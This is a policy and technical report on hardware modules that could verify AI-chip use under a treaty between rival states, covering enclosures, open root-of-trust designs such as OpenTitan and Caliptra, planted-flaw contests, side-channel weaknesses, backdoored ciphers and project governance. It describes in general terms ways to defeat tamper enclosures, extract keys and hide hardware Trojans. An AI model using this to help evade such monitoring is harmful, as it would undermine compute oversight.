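| On-die block | Instructions, memory and internal counters | Difficult from outside, but the chip's maker could do it | Its source code, yes; the finished block, hardly | No, except as new firmware | Little silicon, but a redesign of every accelerator |
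| Chiplet | Data that the accelerator sends through it | Only by work inside the package, or with the maker's help | Yes, before assembly | No | New packaging and a faster chip |
| Memory-stack circuit | The model and intermediate results | Difficult | Partly; the memory maker has secrets too | No | A new kind of memory |
| Plug-in card | Memory contents, if the accelerator allows it | Yes, by altering components along the way | Yes | Yes | Low |
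| Server control module | Power use and the state of the server | Yes, fairly easily | Yes | Yes, easily | Lowest |
| Network card | Traffic between servers, and possibly memory | Traffic, with difficulty; memory reads, more easily | Yes, if the card is a new open design | Often | High-speed circuits and changes to the network |
| Module at the edge of an enclosed server or rack | Everything that crosses the boundary, and total power | Only by breaching the enclosure or hiding a second connection | Yes | Yes, if cooling and repairs allow it | The enclosure, spare parts and lost repairs |

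For rival states, the best option is probably a network card or similar module at the edge of an enclosed server or rack. It captures less detail about what happens inside the accelerators, but neither state has to trust a secret chip to report its own traffic. Ansari also prefers enclosed guarantee processors where states need high assurance, and would use existing counters for domestic rules where companies cooperate.

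### Attacks on exposed connections

In 2025, university researchers recovered secret keys from commercial confidential-computing systems by placing inexpensive devices between server processors and their memory modules, where the wires are exposed. With stolen attestation keys, an attacker can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one. The manufacturers had excluded this kind of physical attack from their security promises. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia doesn't claim its confidential computing can withstand sophisticated tampering.

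An on-die block that keeps its keys and working memory on the chip has no exposed wires carrying them, but anything it stores in outside memory is exposed. Chiplets and memory stacks have short connections inside a package, which are much harder to reach than those of a removable memory module. Plug-in cards, control modules and network cards connect through sockets. A device hidden in the socket could read or change the data unless both ends encrypt it and check it for tampering, which an ordinary accelerator may not be able to do at full speed. For these devices, the enclosure has to cover the socket and cables as well as the module.

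### Enclosures and what they have to survive

Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure, which reveals a break-in but doesn't prevent it, is enough for verifying past conduct under a treaty. They suggest borrowing seals and cameras from nuclear monitoring. Some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, but it would be difficult to defeat thousands of them without leaving a trace. Inspectors might still not discover a stolen key until the next inspection.

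Tamper-responsive enclosures erase the keys inside them when they detect tampering. They usually have a fine conducting mesh in their walls and a sensor that detects when a drill or probe changes the mesh's electrical properties. The sensor needs a battery to keep working during shipping and power cuts.

A physically unclonable function, or PUF, can protect an enclosure that has no power. A PUF turns tiny manufacturing differences into a secret key. In an enclosure PUF, the key comes from measurements of the mesh, so a hole changes the measurements and the device can no longer reconstruct the key. The more common PUFs use variations in a chip's memory cells and would not detect a hole in the casing. An enclosure PUF may take seconds to produce its key, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running machine. O'Gara and colleagues therefore suggest that the same circuit switch to continuous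 monitoring after start-up and delete the key as soon as it detects a breach. An attacker might still read the key from internal wires while the device is using it, so the designers would have to place those wires where nobody can reach them without damaging the mesh.

A host that had exceeded the cap could trip the sensor on purpose to erase the count, then blame a faulty device. Petrie and Aarne propose that each device send a frequent "all OK" signal, so that inspectors can investigate if it stops. The modules could also send out signed, encrypted copies of their counts at short intervals. Genuine false alarms would still be common and could lead to disputes. If 10,000 enclosures each had one false alarm in ten years, the data centre would have nearly three a day.

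The enclosures must also let out heat, up to 1,200 watts for each Blackwell B200 chip. Air cooling needs openings, which Petrie and Aarne would fill with metal foam that blocks any straight path for a tool. For liquid cooling, a sealed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop at the enclosure wall.

The need for repairs limits how large an enclosure can be. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, there were 466 interruptions in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones. A total of around 350 hardware faults would mean one per accelerator about every seven years, but one every five weeks in a rack of 72. A restart might fix some of them. For the rest, the operator would need spare accelerators inside the rack, or inspectors would have to be present whenever technicians opened it.

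High-security enclosures already exist for much smaller devices. In April 2025, four products from IBM and Private Machines held the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken them, although researchers broke an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne think a nation-state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. If each enclosure required weeks of laboratory work, a host could not defeat thousands of them. They also warn that a state that helped design the enclosure could leave in a weakness, such as vulnerability to a particular laser attack.

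Public tests of enclosures for AI hardware are scarce. One flexHEG prototype is a sensor that measures power use in fine detail, not a casing. Another research prototype uses radio waves to detect intrusion, but its developers had tested it only with metal probes. In a talk summarised in BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a hardware developer reported eight attempts to destroy a chip as a response to tampering, most or all on an older Nvidia model. Five destroyed or dislodged the chip, and three left it intact or gave an unclear result. The summary describes the method as suitable for immediate deployment, but the tests included neither a tamper sensor nor an enclosure.

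### How long each option would take

Petrie and Aarne estimate that guarantee processors built into accelerators would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years to replace unprotected hardware in frontier AI development. They allow one to four years to change all the leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for the older chips to become obsolete. For the second period, they assume that the world's stock of computing power keeps growing quickly, so a treaty that slowed this growth would keep the old chips useful for longer. Ansari cites a similar estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for deployment, but Onni Aarne contributed to both estimates, so they are not independent.

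Retrofitting would be faster. Petrie and Aarne expect it to take two to four years if integration is straightforward, with one to three years for a basic tamper-evident enclosure. They estimate that designing an open guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years and that the whole programme would cost $10 million to $100 million. Scher and Thiergart were more optimistic in 2024 and thought developers could design and test one version in less than two years before fitting it to existing chips. The main uncertainty is whether the companies that make accelerators and run data centres would help. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, but in April 2026 Ansari still listed on-chip compute metering among ideas without a working prototype.

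## Whether publishing a design makes it more trustworthy

Both states have to accept the design of the security module's root of trust, wherever the module sits, and Petrie and colleagues want that design to be public. Engineers have argued for decades about whether publishing a design makes a system safer, but they usually have in mind a software company worried about criminals. Under a treaty, the most dangerous attackers are the two governments that depend on the chip.

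Once a design is published, neither state has to ask the other for access. Either can read the RTL, simulate it, try to prove that it behaves correctly and build its own version. *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* (2024) shows that outsiders can build their own version. It describes how researchers turned OpenTitan into a security block for a larger chip, adding a port and a converter to connect it to the rest of the system.

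Keeping the design secret would protect little, because both states would have to see it before approving it and the host state has the finished chip. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) applies to chips a principle that Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for ciphers in 1883: a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The two states could still share the design only with each other. That would make the chip harder for criminals and third countries to attack, but the states would lose reviewers at universities and companies, who have more reason than a government to publish what they find.

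Attackers can also download the published files, and few people can read them well. OpenTitan has more than 300 contributors, but some may have changed only a few lines of its very large code base. A state that finds a flaw may keep it secret to use later.

### Anderson's equivalence argument

The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson (2005) argued in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* that, under ideal conditions, publishing a design helps attackers and defenders equally. He relied on a formula for software testing in general, which Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) had derived in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species, and the limits of software*.

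Suppose a random test triggers flaw number i with a small probability E_i. The chance that nobody has triggered it after t tests is about e^(−E_i t). If engineers fix each flaw as soon as they find it, the chance that the next test fails is the sum over all the flaws:

E(t) = Σ E_i e^(−E_i t) ≈ K/t

The constant K depends on the quality of the original work. After 10,000 hours of testing, testers have probably removed most of the flaws that turn up more often than once in 10,000 hours, so finding the next one takes roughly another 10,000 hours.

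Suppose that secrecy makes every flaw λ times harder to find, with K = 1 and λ = 4. Testers who spend 10,000 hours on the secret design make only as much progress as they would in 2,500 hours on an open one. An attacker with the source code could therefore find the next flaw in about 2,500 hours. Without it, the attacker needs four times as long, or 10,000 hours. An attacker would need the same time against an open design after 10,000 hours of testing, so λ cancels out.

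The result holds only if there are enough flaws for statistics to apply, the flaws are independent of each other, people discover them at random, and someone fixes each one immediately. Anderson did not think real systems meet these conditions, and he wanted to draw attention to the departures, which determine whether openness helps in a given case.

One departure is that K may differ between open and closed designs. Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue in *Part III* of the flexHEG reports that commercial chip developers hurry to market and cut back on security testing, so an unhurried, open process with expert review could produce a more secure chip. Anderson likewise suggests that people may write code more carefully when they know others will read it.

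### Where the argument fails between rival states

In Anderson's calculation, secrecy slows everyone down equally. But if one state's industry designed a secret chip, that state's government could probably get the source code and search for flaws at full speed. With the figures above, it would need 2,500 hours to find one, while its rival would need 10,000. Publishing the design removes this advantage, and for a treaty that is a better reason to publish than any claim that open designs have fewer flaws.

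The states also can't count on each other to report flaws. Anderson notes that the US government prefers to hear about vulnerabilities in some products first, so that its agencies can exploit them for a while. A treaty state that found a flaw revealing the module's private key could use it as a host, but as an inspector it would want nobody to be able to. Its decision to report the flaw would depend largely on whether it expected its rival to find it too.

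That depends on how much reviewing each state can do. Suppose a chip has 20 flaws, each of which takes 50,000 hours to find on average. State A spends 100,000 hours searching, about 50 years of work for one person, and state B spends 10,000. State A has a 1 − e^(−2), or 86%, chance of finding each flaw, so it finds about 17. State B has an 18% chance, so it finds about four. If B reports everything and A reports nothing, A still has about 14 flaws that only it knows. If B had also spent 100,000 hours, A would have only about two, and would gain little by keeping them secret.

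The imbalance is much worse in a large system. Anderson considers one with a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find one, but a defender who spends a million hours has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding that same flaw. This is another reason to keep the module small, since two well-staffed teams could hope to find nearly every flaw in a small one. Anderson also expects recently added code to cause most failures, which favours a design that the states freeze.

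A published design may still get little scrutiny. Anderson doubts that volunteers would study an obscure part of an open system as closely as an enemy government might. A design that few people examine can seem more secure than it is. Banks used special processors to protect cash-machine PINs for about 20 years, and few people outside the industry paid attention to them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, more attacks soon followed, and the technology lost most of its value.

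### What reviewers have found

One study used information-flow tracking to examine the controller of OpenTitan's one-time-programmable memory. In this technique, a simulator labels a secret value and every signal it influences, then raises an alarm if the label reaches a forbidden place. *Information Flow Coverage Metrics for Hardware Security Verification* (2023) gives an example from the same controller, where a constant built into the circuit encrypts the secrets in the memory. No information about that constant should ever leave the controller.

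According to IEEE Computer Society's *OpenTitan Security Verification* (2025), a summary of the study, the researchers found a potential weakness, traced its cause and proposed a repair, and OpenTitan issued a patch. In a shorter account, *Security verification of an open source hardware root of trust*, two of the researchers, Rizzo and Oberg, say that the tool led to improvements that ordinary functional tests can miss. But Rizzo represented OpenTitan and Oberg represented Cycuity, which makes the tool, so this was not an audit by a rival. The method also follows the label only through the situations that testers choose to simulate.

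Bug-finding contests offer a different kind of evidence, because the organisers plant the flaws and know what they are. HackTheSilicon has run 15 contests since 2018 with more than 1,600 participants, and recent ones have used OpenTitan. Paria, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions*, describe the methods they used in three of the contests in 2024 and 2025. Several of the planted flaws would be serious in a treaty module.

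| Planted flaw | Possible consequence under a treaty | Method that exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging stays on in the production state | The host could inspect a working module | Simulation with OpenTitan's own tests |
| Parts of an encryption key reach a register that software can read | Firmware could copy the key | Formal check of information flow |
| The power controller skips the check of the start-up code in some states | Altered start-up code could run unnoticed | Lint, an automatic scan for suspicious code |
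| A health test on the random source never reports failure | Poor random numbers could make keys guessable | Fuzzing, which varies the inputs automatically to reach untested behaviour |

No single method was enough, and the participants had to confirm each suspicion separately because many alarms had harmless causes. They also knew the design contained flaws, which the organisers had modelled on known types of error. A government trying to hide a Trojan could run the same tools beforehand and revise the Trojan until none raised an alarm.

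OpenTitan's 40,000 regression tests are similarly hard to interpret. Engineers usually judge tests by coverage, the share of the code or of the circuit's possible states that the tests exercise. Paria and colleagues point out that ordinary coverage doesn't measure how well the tests have explored hostile situations. A test can run every line of the code that protects a key without trying the sequence of commands that extracts the key.

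Formal verification can go further, because a program checks every behaviour that a mathematical model of the circuit allows, then either proves a stated property or produces a counterexample. But people still have to choose the right properties, and a model of the circuit's logic omits its power consumption, which can reveal a key to anyone who measures it.

### A disputed weakness in Caliptra

Adams Bridge, the part of Caliptra that computes quantum-resistant signatures, illustrates the problem. A chip's power use varies slightly with the numbers it processes. Designers can hide this by masking, which splits each secret number into random shares that individually reveal nothing. Masking takes up chip space and processing time, and Adams Bridge uses it for only some operations. For the others, its designers rely on shuffling the order of the steps and on the number of possibilities an attacker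 would have to search. *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware* (2026) reports that the block has 30 modules and the equivalent of about 1.17 million gates, and that some of its paths process unmasked values.

The first version was released in October 2024. *The 1-Bit Barrier is Universal* (2026) lists three independent analyses from 2025 and 2026. In one, Karabulut and Azarderakhsh attacked the signature circuitry using real power measurements. In another, Saarinen concluded from the RTL that the circuit does not split the signing key into shares, as full masking would require. Outsiders therefore took between a few months and a little over a year to report the first problem. Accounts from 2026 disagree about how far the second version, released in October 2025, extended the masking.

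*Machine-Checked Cardinality Bounds for Masked Barrett Reduction* (2026) adds a computer-checked proof that each wire in a certain kind of masked circuit reveals at most one bit per observation. The proof for a chain of such circuits requires fresh random masks between stages. Adams Bridge does not add them, so that proof doesn't apply to it. Earlier papers in the same series flagged 165 wires as potentially insecure and estimated that the design loses 25 to 29 bits of its security margin. A loss of 25 bits would make an attack about 34 million times easier. These are preprints from a single research programme, and the wire count is deliberately cautious, so it may include harmless ones.

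A host state could also measure the module's power use in its own laboratory. Because the code was public, university researchers could dispute the designers' reasoning without permission. A government could have found the same weakness earlier and kept it secret.

### Laboratory tests of the finished chip

Power and fault attacks depend on physics, so OpenTitan's developers use both simulation and laboratory tests to look for weaknesses to them. lowRISC's *OpenTitan's Pre-Silicon Security Simulation and Verification* explains that they need both because measurements on an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip that stands in for the real one, capture the behaviour of the whole device. This makes it hard to trace a leak to a particular piece of RTL (the code that describes the chip's circuits).

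Fraunhofer AISEC tested engineering samples and production versions of Earl Grey with lasers, electromagnetic pulses and power measurements, assuming a very capable attacker with physical access. Its *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* says the tests led to several hardening measures, which should also benefit later chips. Fraunhofer AISEC became an official testing partner in June 2026, according to lowRISC's *Fraunhofer AISEC joins OpenTitan coalition as an official security testing partner* (2026).

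The institute's public accounts do not list the flaws it found or the attacks that succeeded. The institute also worked with Google, lowRISC and Nuvoton, and lowRISC supplied special test firmware. A Chinese government laboratory would have little reason to accept the result on trust, but it could use the published catalogue of tests to repeat the work on its own samples. That would be harder with a closed commercial chip.

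### AI systems as reviewers

AI could help a weaker state that lacks reviewing time, but the results so far are uneven. *AttackonCTF* (Rostami, Singh and colleagues, 2026), by the organisers of HackTheSilicon, tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 50 flaws planted in OpenTitan. Given a list of differences between the altered code and the original, the models found 83% of the flaws, and 67% of their reports were correct. After the researchers rewrote the code to look different but work the same way, the models found 54% of the flaws, and only 15.5% of their reports were correct, or more than five false alarms for every correct report. Models given the full code and background material did about as badly after the rewriting.

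Rostami and colleagues conclude that the models mostly compare code with a clean original and do little real security analysis. That may be too harsh, because the researchers deliberately rewrote the code to scatter the clues to each flaw, which would make it harder for anyone to audit, and the models still found about half of the flaws. The models also date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. Treaty parties could still use comparison to check a proposed update against the version they had approved, but they would have no clean original for the first audit.

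False alarms are a common problem. *LLM-Assisted Detection and Repair of Hardware Security Vulnerabilities in Verilog Designs* (2026) found that a language model reported weaknesses in sound circuits and sometimes could not repair the flaws it correctly identified. The paper suggests telling the model what each circuit is supposed to do. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) describes a specialised classifier that did much better on its own data, with 89% of its reports correct.

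Another remedy is to make the AI demonstrate any flaw it reports. Paria and colleagues had a model write tests that triggered reported flaws in simulation, and *Mjolnir* (2026) describes AI agents that find and reproduce vulnerabilities in root-of-trust firmware and RTL. Cheap, reliable searches would help both states and make them more likely to find the same flaws in a small design. But a state with a much better private model would be in the position of state A in the earlier example.

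### Weaknesses that survive publication

A designer can also leave in a weakness that readers cannot recognise. Dual_EC_DRBG is a random-number generator that NIST, the US standards agency, published in 2006. The standard specified two points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object on which it is easy to multiply a point by a number but infeasible to work out the number from the result. The generator keeps a secret number s and repeats two calculations:

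output = most of the x-coordinate of s × Q

next s = x-coordinate of s × P

Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = d × Q. From one output, they can recover s × Q by trying all 65,536 possibilities for the 16 bits that the generator leaves out. Multiplying this by d gives s × P, and its x-coordinate is the next secret number. They can then predict everything the generator will produce, which nobody else can do from the same document.

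Publication did help, because two Microsoft researchers pointed out this possibility in 2007. But they could not tell whether anyone knew d. NIST advised against the generator only in 2013, after press reports based on leaked documents suggested that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, had planted a back door. A treaty module would face the same risk if its design contained an unexplained constant. Designers can reduce this risk by deriving each constant from a public rule that leaves them no choice of value.

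The Data Encryption Standard (DES) is a more ambiguous case. IBM designed this cipher with NSA involvement, and the US government adopted it in 1977. Its eight tables of numbers, known as S-boxes, were public, but the reasons for choosing those numbers were not, and critics suspected a hidden weakness. In 1990 the cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful new attack called differential cryptanalysis. The tables resisted it unusually well, and IBM later confirmed that its designers had known about the attack in the 1970s and kept it secret.

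Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened both standards. For DES, the key length fits this speculation better than the tables do. Critics said from the start that the 56-bit key was too short, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine found one in less than three days. The tables pose a harder problem for a treaty because, for more than a decade, everyone could read them but only a few people in one country could judge them properly. A state with secret knowledge of attacks might have the same advantage with a published chip.

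Aarne and Petrie think a detailed international review, in which the designers justify every choice, could probably settle such concerns, but very suspicious states might insist on designing a new module together. They expect physical defences to be harder to review than cryptography, because the science behind them is less mature.

### The design and the chip

Bellemare separates two assumptions behind trust in a secure chip: that its design is sound, and that the manufacturer followed the design. If the design is published, both states can test each other's objections against the same text and prove that the circuit it describes has particular properties, but they cannot prove that they have thought of every property that matters.

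Publishing a design provides no evidence about what the manufacturer did. If a foundry added a circuit that leaked the private key, the public RTL would be unchanged, and every proof about it would still be correct.

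## Who controls open hardware projects, and whether rival states could share them

Anyone can copy the source code of OpenTitan and Caliptra, but only a few organisations decide what goes into the official versions. Two rival states that adopted one of these designs for a treaty module would both want a say in later changes. They would also want to know that neither government could shut out the other's engineers.

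### How OpenTitan makes decisions

lowRISC controls the project's basic rules. Under OpenTitan's *Technical Charter*, lowRISC owns the trademarks, and its board of directors must approve any change to the charter or to the project's goals.

Two committees make most of OpenTitan's other decisions. The Governing Board sets the strategy and publishes the roadmap. Its four members represent lowRISC, Google, Nuvoton and the German security company Giesecke+Devrient. The Technical Committee votes on formal proposals for large changes and appoints the committers, who can write to the official code repository. Anyone may suggest a change, but a committer has to approve it. Both committees aim for consensus. If they have to vote, a proposal passes only if at least 60% of the members take part and at least 75% of those voting are in favour.

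On a board of four, at least three members must therefore agree, and any two can block a decision. If a Chinese company joined as a fifth member, the other four could outvote it. Google would have only one vote in five, so neither China nor the United States could count on a veto. The rules give votes to organisations rather than countries, so several companies from one country could each hold a seat.

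Organisations get these seats through paid membership. OpenTitan gives gold members one seat on each committee, while silver members get one on the Technical Committee only. Bronze members have no seat, but their employees can join the working groups that discuss detailed design questions. The free membership for public bodies also gives access to the working groups but no vote. lowRISC can change the benefits of any tier at its sole discretion. The minutes of both committees are confidential, so a state without a seat would see the changes to the code but not the committees' discussions.

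No mainland Chinese organisation has a seat on the Governing Board. The partners lowRISC lists are American, European and Taiwanese. The seat held by Nuvoton, a Taiwanese company, might itself be a problem for Beijing, which claims Taiwan as part of China.

### How Caliptra makes decisions

Caliptra's technical committee consists of its four founding companies: AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. According to a CHIPS Alliance presentation, major technical decisions need a three-quarters vote, or three of the four companies. The committee also decides how the project is run and who may use the Caliptra name. All four companies are American and design AI accelerators, so they would have a commercial interest in any treaty that restricted accelerators.

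Outsiders can attend meetings and contribute code. They first sign a free contributor licence agreement, which lets the project use their work. OpenTitan's version also asks contributors to confirm that the work is their own. These agreements protect the projects from copyright and patent disputes, but they would not reveal that a contributor worked for an intelligence agency.

*Caliptra Contributing Process*, by Whitehead and Trippel, lets outsiders submit small changes directly for review but requires a written proposal and the committee's approval for large ones, such as changes to the start-up process or the security design. The consortium then runs the tests, including some with proprietary tools, and signs off on anything critical to security. A Chinese engineer could therefore propose improvements to Caliptra, but American companies would decide whether to accept them.

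Chinese organisations have more influence in the CHIPS Alliance, which hosts Caliptra. CHIPS Alliance's *Governance* lists nine governing board members, including one from VeriSilicon, a chip-design company based in Shanghai, and one from the Institute of Software of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (ISCAS) in Beijing. CHIPS Alliance's *Members* lists Futurewei, an American research subsidiary of Huawei. An earlier CHIPS Alliance list put the Chinese technology company Alibaba in the top tier, but the 2026 list doesn't.

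A seat on the board of the CHIPS Alliance, which is run by the Linux Foundation, an American non-profit, is cheap by government standards. Under the foundation's *Directed Fund Participation Agreement* (2022), top-tier members paid $30,000 a year and could each appoint a board member. A large company also had to join the Linux Foundation, for at least $20,000. CHIPS Alliance's *Our Vision and Priorities for 2026* announced a 25% increase in the alliance's own fees. The 2022 agreement allows the board to exclude organisations only for reasonable, non-discriminatory reasons.

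However, the board sets general policy and leaves each project to run itself. VeriSilicon and ISCAS have no vote on Caliptra's committee, which makes the decisions that would matter for a treaty. Individual engineers in China may have contributed to either project, but neither publishes a breakdown of contributors by country.

### What US law allows

American engineers can share a published design with Chinese colleagues more easily than a secret one, because the US Commerce Department's export rules do not apply to unclassified technology or software that is publicly available and can be passed on without restriction. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software* explains that the foundation's open-source projects meet this condition, and foundation guidance counts hardware designs as a form of open source.

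According to the Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography*, developers who publish code that uses non-standard cryptography may have to email its web address to the US Commerce Department and the NSA. They rarely have to, because a cipher normally stops counting as non-standard once someone has published it.

The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that generally cannot receive controlled American technology without a licence. Since 2022, the department has made an exception for standards work, which lets companies share some less sensitive technology with these organisations while developing a standard for publication. Two states might be able to draft a module's specification under this exception, but designing and manufacturing the chip would probably go beyond standards work.

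The US Treasury has a separate sanctions list, and Americans generally may not do business with the people and organisations on it. The Linux Foundation's *About OFAC Sanctions* warns that people can break these rules unknowingly, and that many of the restrictions apply even to public technology. A company on the Entity List could therefore sometimes take part in an open project when a sanctioned company could not.

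| Help from the project | Does publication exempt it from US export rules? | If the recipient is on a US list |
|---|---|---|
| Public code and specifications | Yes | A company on the Entity List can still use them |
| Public discussion and code review | Yes, if everything in it is public | Working with a sanctioned organisation may still be illegal |
| Members-only documents and early warnings of flaws | No | Sharing them with a company on the Entity List may require a licence |
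| Consulting on building or certifying a chip | No, if it involves unpublished know-how | It may require a licence, and sanctions would normally forbid it |
| Use of the project's name | Not relevant, because this is a contract | Sanctions would normally forbid the contract |

OpenTitan's gold members get early warnings if they sign a confidentiality agreement. These warnings would be especially sensitive under a treaty, because a state whose companies received them could attack modules that its rival still believed were sound.

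Governments that wanted a treaty could license their engineers to work together. But the engineers might need to begin years before the treaty was signed, and either government could withdraw its permission during a dispute. British export and sanctions laws would also apply to lowRISC.

### Political pressure on RISC-V and Linux

OpenTitan and Caliptra both use processors based on RISC-V, a public instruction set (the list of basic commands a processor understands). RISC-V International, which maintains the standard, moved its headquarters from the United States to Switzerland in March 2020. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the move was partly meant to protect the organisation from geopolitics. Because RISC-V International operates outside the United States, the US Commerce Department cannot stop it from publishing standards or working with Chinese companies.

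According to its own *ICT and RISC-V*, the Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was a founding member of the organisation, and one of the institute's professors, Yungang Bao, had a seat on the board.

American participants remained subject to US law after the move. *Do RISC-V restrictions signal the failure of the US export controls* (Tech Wire Asia, October 2023) reported a proposal to require any American person or company to get an export licence before working with Chinese organisations on RISC-V. In statements to Reuters carried by Dawn, Senator Marco Rubio accused China of using open-source chip designs to avoid sanctions, and Senator Mark Warner feared that export laws were "not equipped to deal with the challenge of open-source software". The Commerce Department said it was constantly reviewing its controls.

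Such a licence requirement could also stop American and Chinese engineers from working together on OpenTitan or Caliptra, because both contain RISC-V processors. American and Chinese organisations were still cooperating on open hardware in 2026, when VeriSilicon and ISCAS sat on the CHIPS Alliance board under a chairman from Google. The Linux Foundation's *US Export Controls and Open Source Technology* (2020), updated in 2026, still gives guidance on collaborating across borders.

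Open-source projects can exclude people. In October 2024, Linux, the open-source core of many operating systems, removed 11 Russians from its list of maintainers, the developers who oversee particular parts of the code. The Record's *Linux creator approves de-listing of several kernel maintainers associated with Russia* reports that it was unclear who had made the decision. A senior developer announced it, citing "various compliance requirements", and Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, refused to reverse it.

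Another maintainer, James Bottomley, later explained that the restrictions covered developers who worked for an organisation on the US sanctions list, or for one owned or controlled by a listed organisation. Those removed could return if they proved they did not work for one. According to a reader's comment on LWN (2024), a Linux news site, one of them had returned by early November. In 2023 the Linux project had already rejected code from an employee of Baikal Electronics, a sanctioned Russian chip company.

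The Linux Foundation's *Navigating Global Regulations and Open Source* (January 2025) gave developers general advice on sanctions. By April, sanctions had become a concern for OpenBMC, which makes server management software. In *Update on some maintainers / contributors*, Fertser (2025) passed on the foundation's warning that developers must be "cautious about who you interact with".

The Russian developers could still download and modify Linux, but they had lost their authority over the official version. If a treaty module's project removed one state's engineers in the same way, that state could no longer help decide on repairs. Sanctions are most likely during a crisis, when both states would also have the most reason to doubt the module's reports.

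### Separate versions and national ciphers

A state that lost its place in either project could copy the code and develop a separate version, called a fork. OpenTitan and Caliptra both use the Apache 2.0 licence, so the state would need no permission except to use the project's name. A fork would protect the state from exclusion, but it and its rival would no longer be reviewing the same design.

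Different national ciphers could cause a split even without a dispute. OpenTitan is designing Earl Grey 2 to support CNSA 2.0, the set of algorithms that the NSA specifies for US national security systems. Caliptra 2.0 is also moving to this set. China has its own standards for commercial cryptography:

| Task | CNSA 2.0 | Chinese standard |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting data | AES with a 256-bit key | SM4 with a 128-bit key |
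| Computing fingerprints | SHA-384 or SHA-512 | SM3, with a 256-bit result |
| Signing messages | ML-DSA-87 | SM2 |
| Agreeing on a shared key | ML-KEM-1024 | SM2 |

A large quantum computer could break SM2 but is not expected to break ML-DSA or ML-KEM. In 2025 China began seeking proposals for its own quantum-resistant standards, so the two countries' standards may still differ after both have replaced their older ciphers.

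A Chinese version of Earl Grey would need new circuits for SM3 and SM4, with new protection against attackers who measure the chip's power use. It would also need different signature checks in the permanent start-up code. The chip's programmable cryptographic processor could probably run SM2 as a new program, without changes to the processor's hardware.

If each state used its own version of the chip, more flaws would go unfound. In the earlier example, a chip has 20 flaws, each taking 50,000 hours to find on average. If the two states each spend 100,000 hours on the same chip and report everything, they have a 1 − e^(−4), or 98%, chance of finding each flaw, and about 0.4 flaws remain. If each state spends its 100,000 hours on its own version, about 2.7 flaws remain in each. They could still share findings on any parts the versions had in common, but those would not include the circuits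 that protect the keys.

Each state would also have to rely on the other's cryptographic algorithms. If a Chinese version of the chip signed its reports with a Chinese algorithm, a US inspector might suspect that China knew of a weakness in it. China could have the same worry about an algorithm that the NSA had approved, especially after Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator widely believed to contain an NSA backdoor.

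The states could instead put both sets of ciphers in a single chip. It would sign each report with one American and one Chinese algorithm, and the inspecting state would accept the report only if both signatures were valid. A secret weakness in one algorithm would then not be enough to forge a report. The chip would also check two signatures on any new firmware and encrypt confidential data twice. Including both sets would make the chip larger and slower to review, and both keys could still depend on the same random-number circuit.

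### Who could look after a shared design

An existing foundation would be the quickest choice. lowRISC presents itself as a neutral home for engineers, and it has joined the OpenHW Foundation, which the Eclipse Foundation runs and calls a "vendor-neutral steward". Both offer neutrality between companies, which is easier to provide than neutrality between hostile governments. The CHIPS Alliance already has Chinese members and lets each project choose its own rules, so it could in principle host a project in which two states had equal votes. But the Linux Foundation, which hosts the alliance, would have to obey US sanctions, and the alliance's charter requires the foundation or a related company to hold project trademarks.

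A body in a neutral state would be less exposed to either government. RISC-V International is the obvious model, although it maintains a standard and does not supervise the production of security chips. No one appears to have developed a proposal for putting a treaty module under such a body. Its host country could also join other countries' sanctions, as Switzerland joined the European Union's sanctions against Russia in 2022. The United States and China could still forbid their own engineers to take part.

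A treaty organisation could give both states a veto over every new version, and the treaty could require them to let their engineers participate. In the closest published proposal, Petrie and colleagues suggest that a group of states could share control of the rules that flexHEG devices enforce. The states would still have to decide who maintained the source code.

A veto could let a state that was exploiting a flaw block the repair. The treaty could let either side stop using a faulty version until they agreed on a fix, but a host state might then invent a flaw to interrupt the monitoring. An independent technical panel could judge such claims, if both states accepted its members.

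A treaty organisation could start from a frozen copy of OpenTitan or Caliptra and require both states to approve each later change. This would also be a fork, but one that both states reviewed. They would have to examine each fix from the original project before adopting it, and attackers could study the published fix in the meantime.

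## How rival states could design a module together

A frozen copy of OpenTitan or Caliptra would still contain thousands of decisions that a few companies' engineers made for their own purposes. In Part III of the flexHEG reports, Aarne and Petrie describe three routes to a design that rivals could accept:

- The states adapt an existing design. Both review it and change whatever either finds unacceptable.
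- Engineers from both states design a new one together.
- Each state supplies some of the components, in an arrangement where neither has to trust the other's parts.

Adapting an existing design looks like the cheapest option. Many commercial security circuits are too tightly integrated with the manufacturer's own secret processors for other companies to copy them separately, but open projects avoid this problem. These projects usually have little money, though governments could easily fund them. A review of a finished design could still miss a deliberate weakness like the one suspected in the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. If the rival states designed the module together, an engineer who wanted to plant such a weakness would have to justify that choice over every alternative to the other side's experts.

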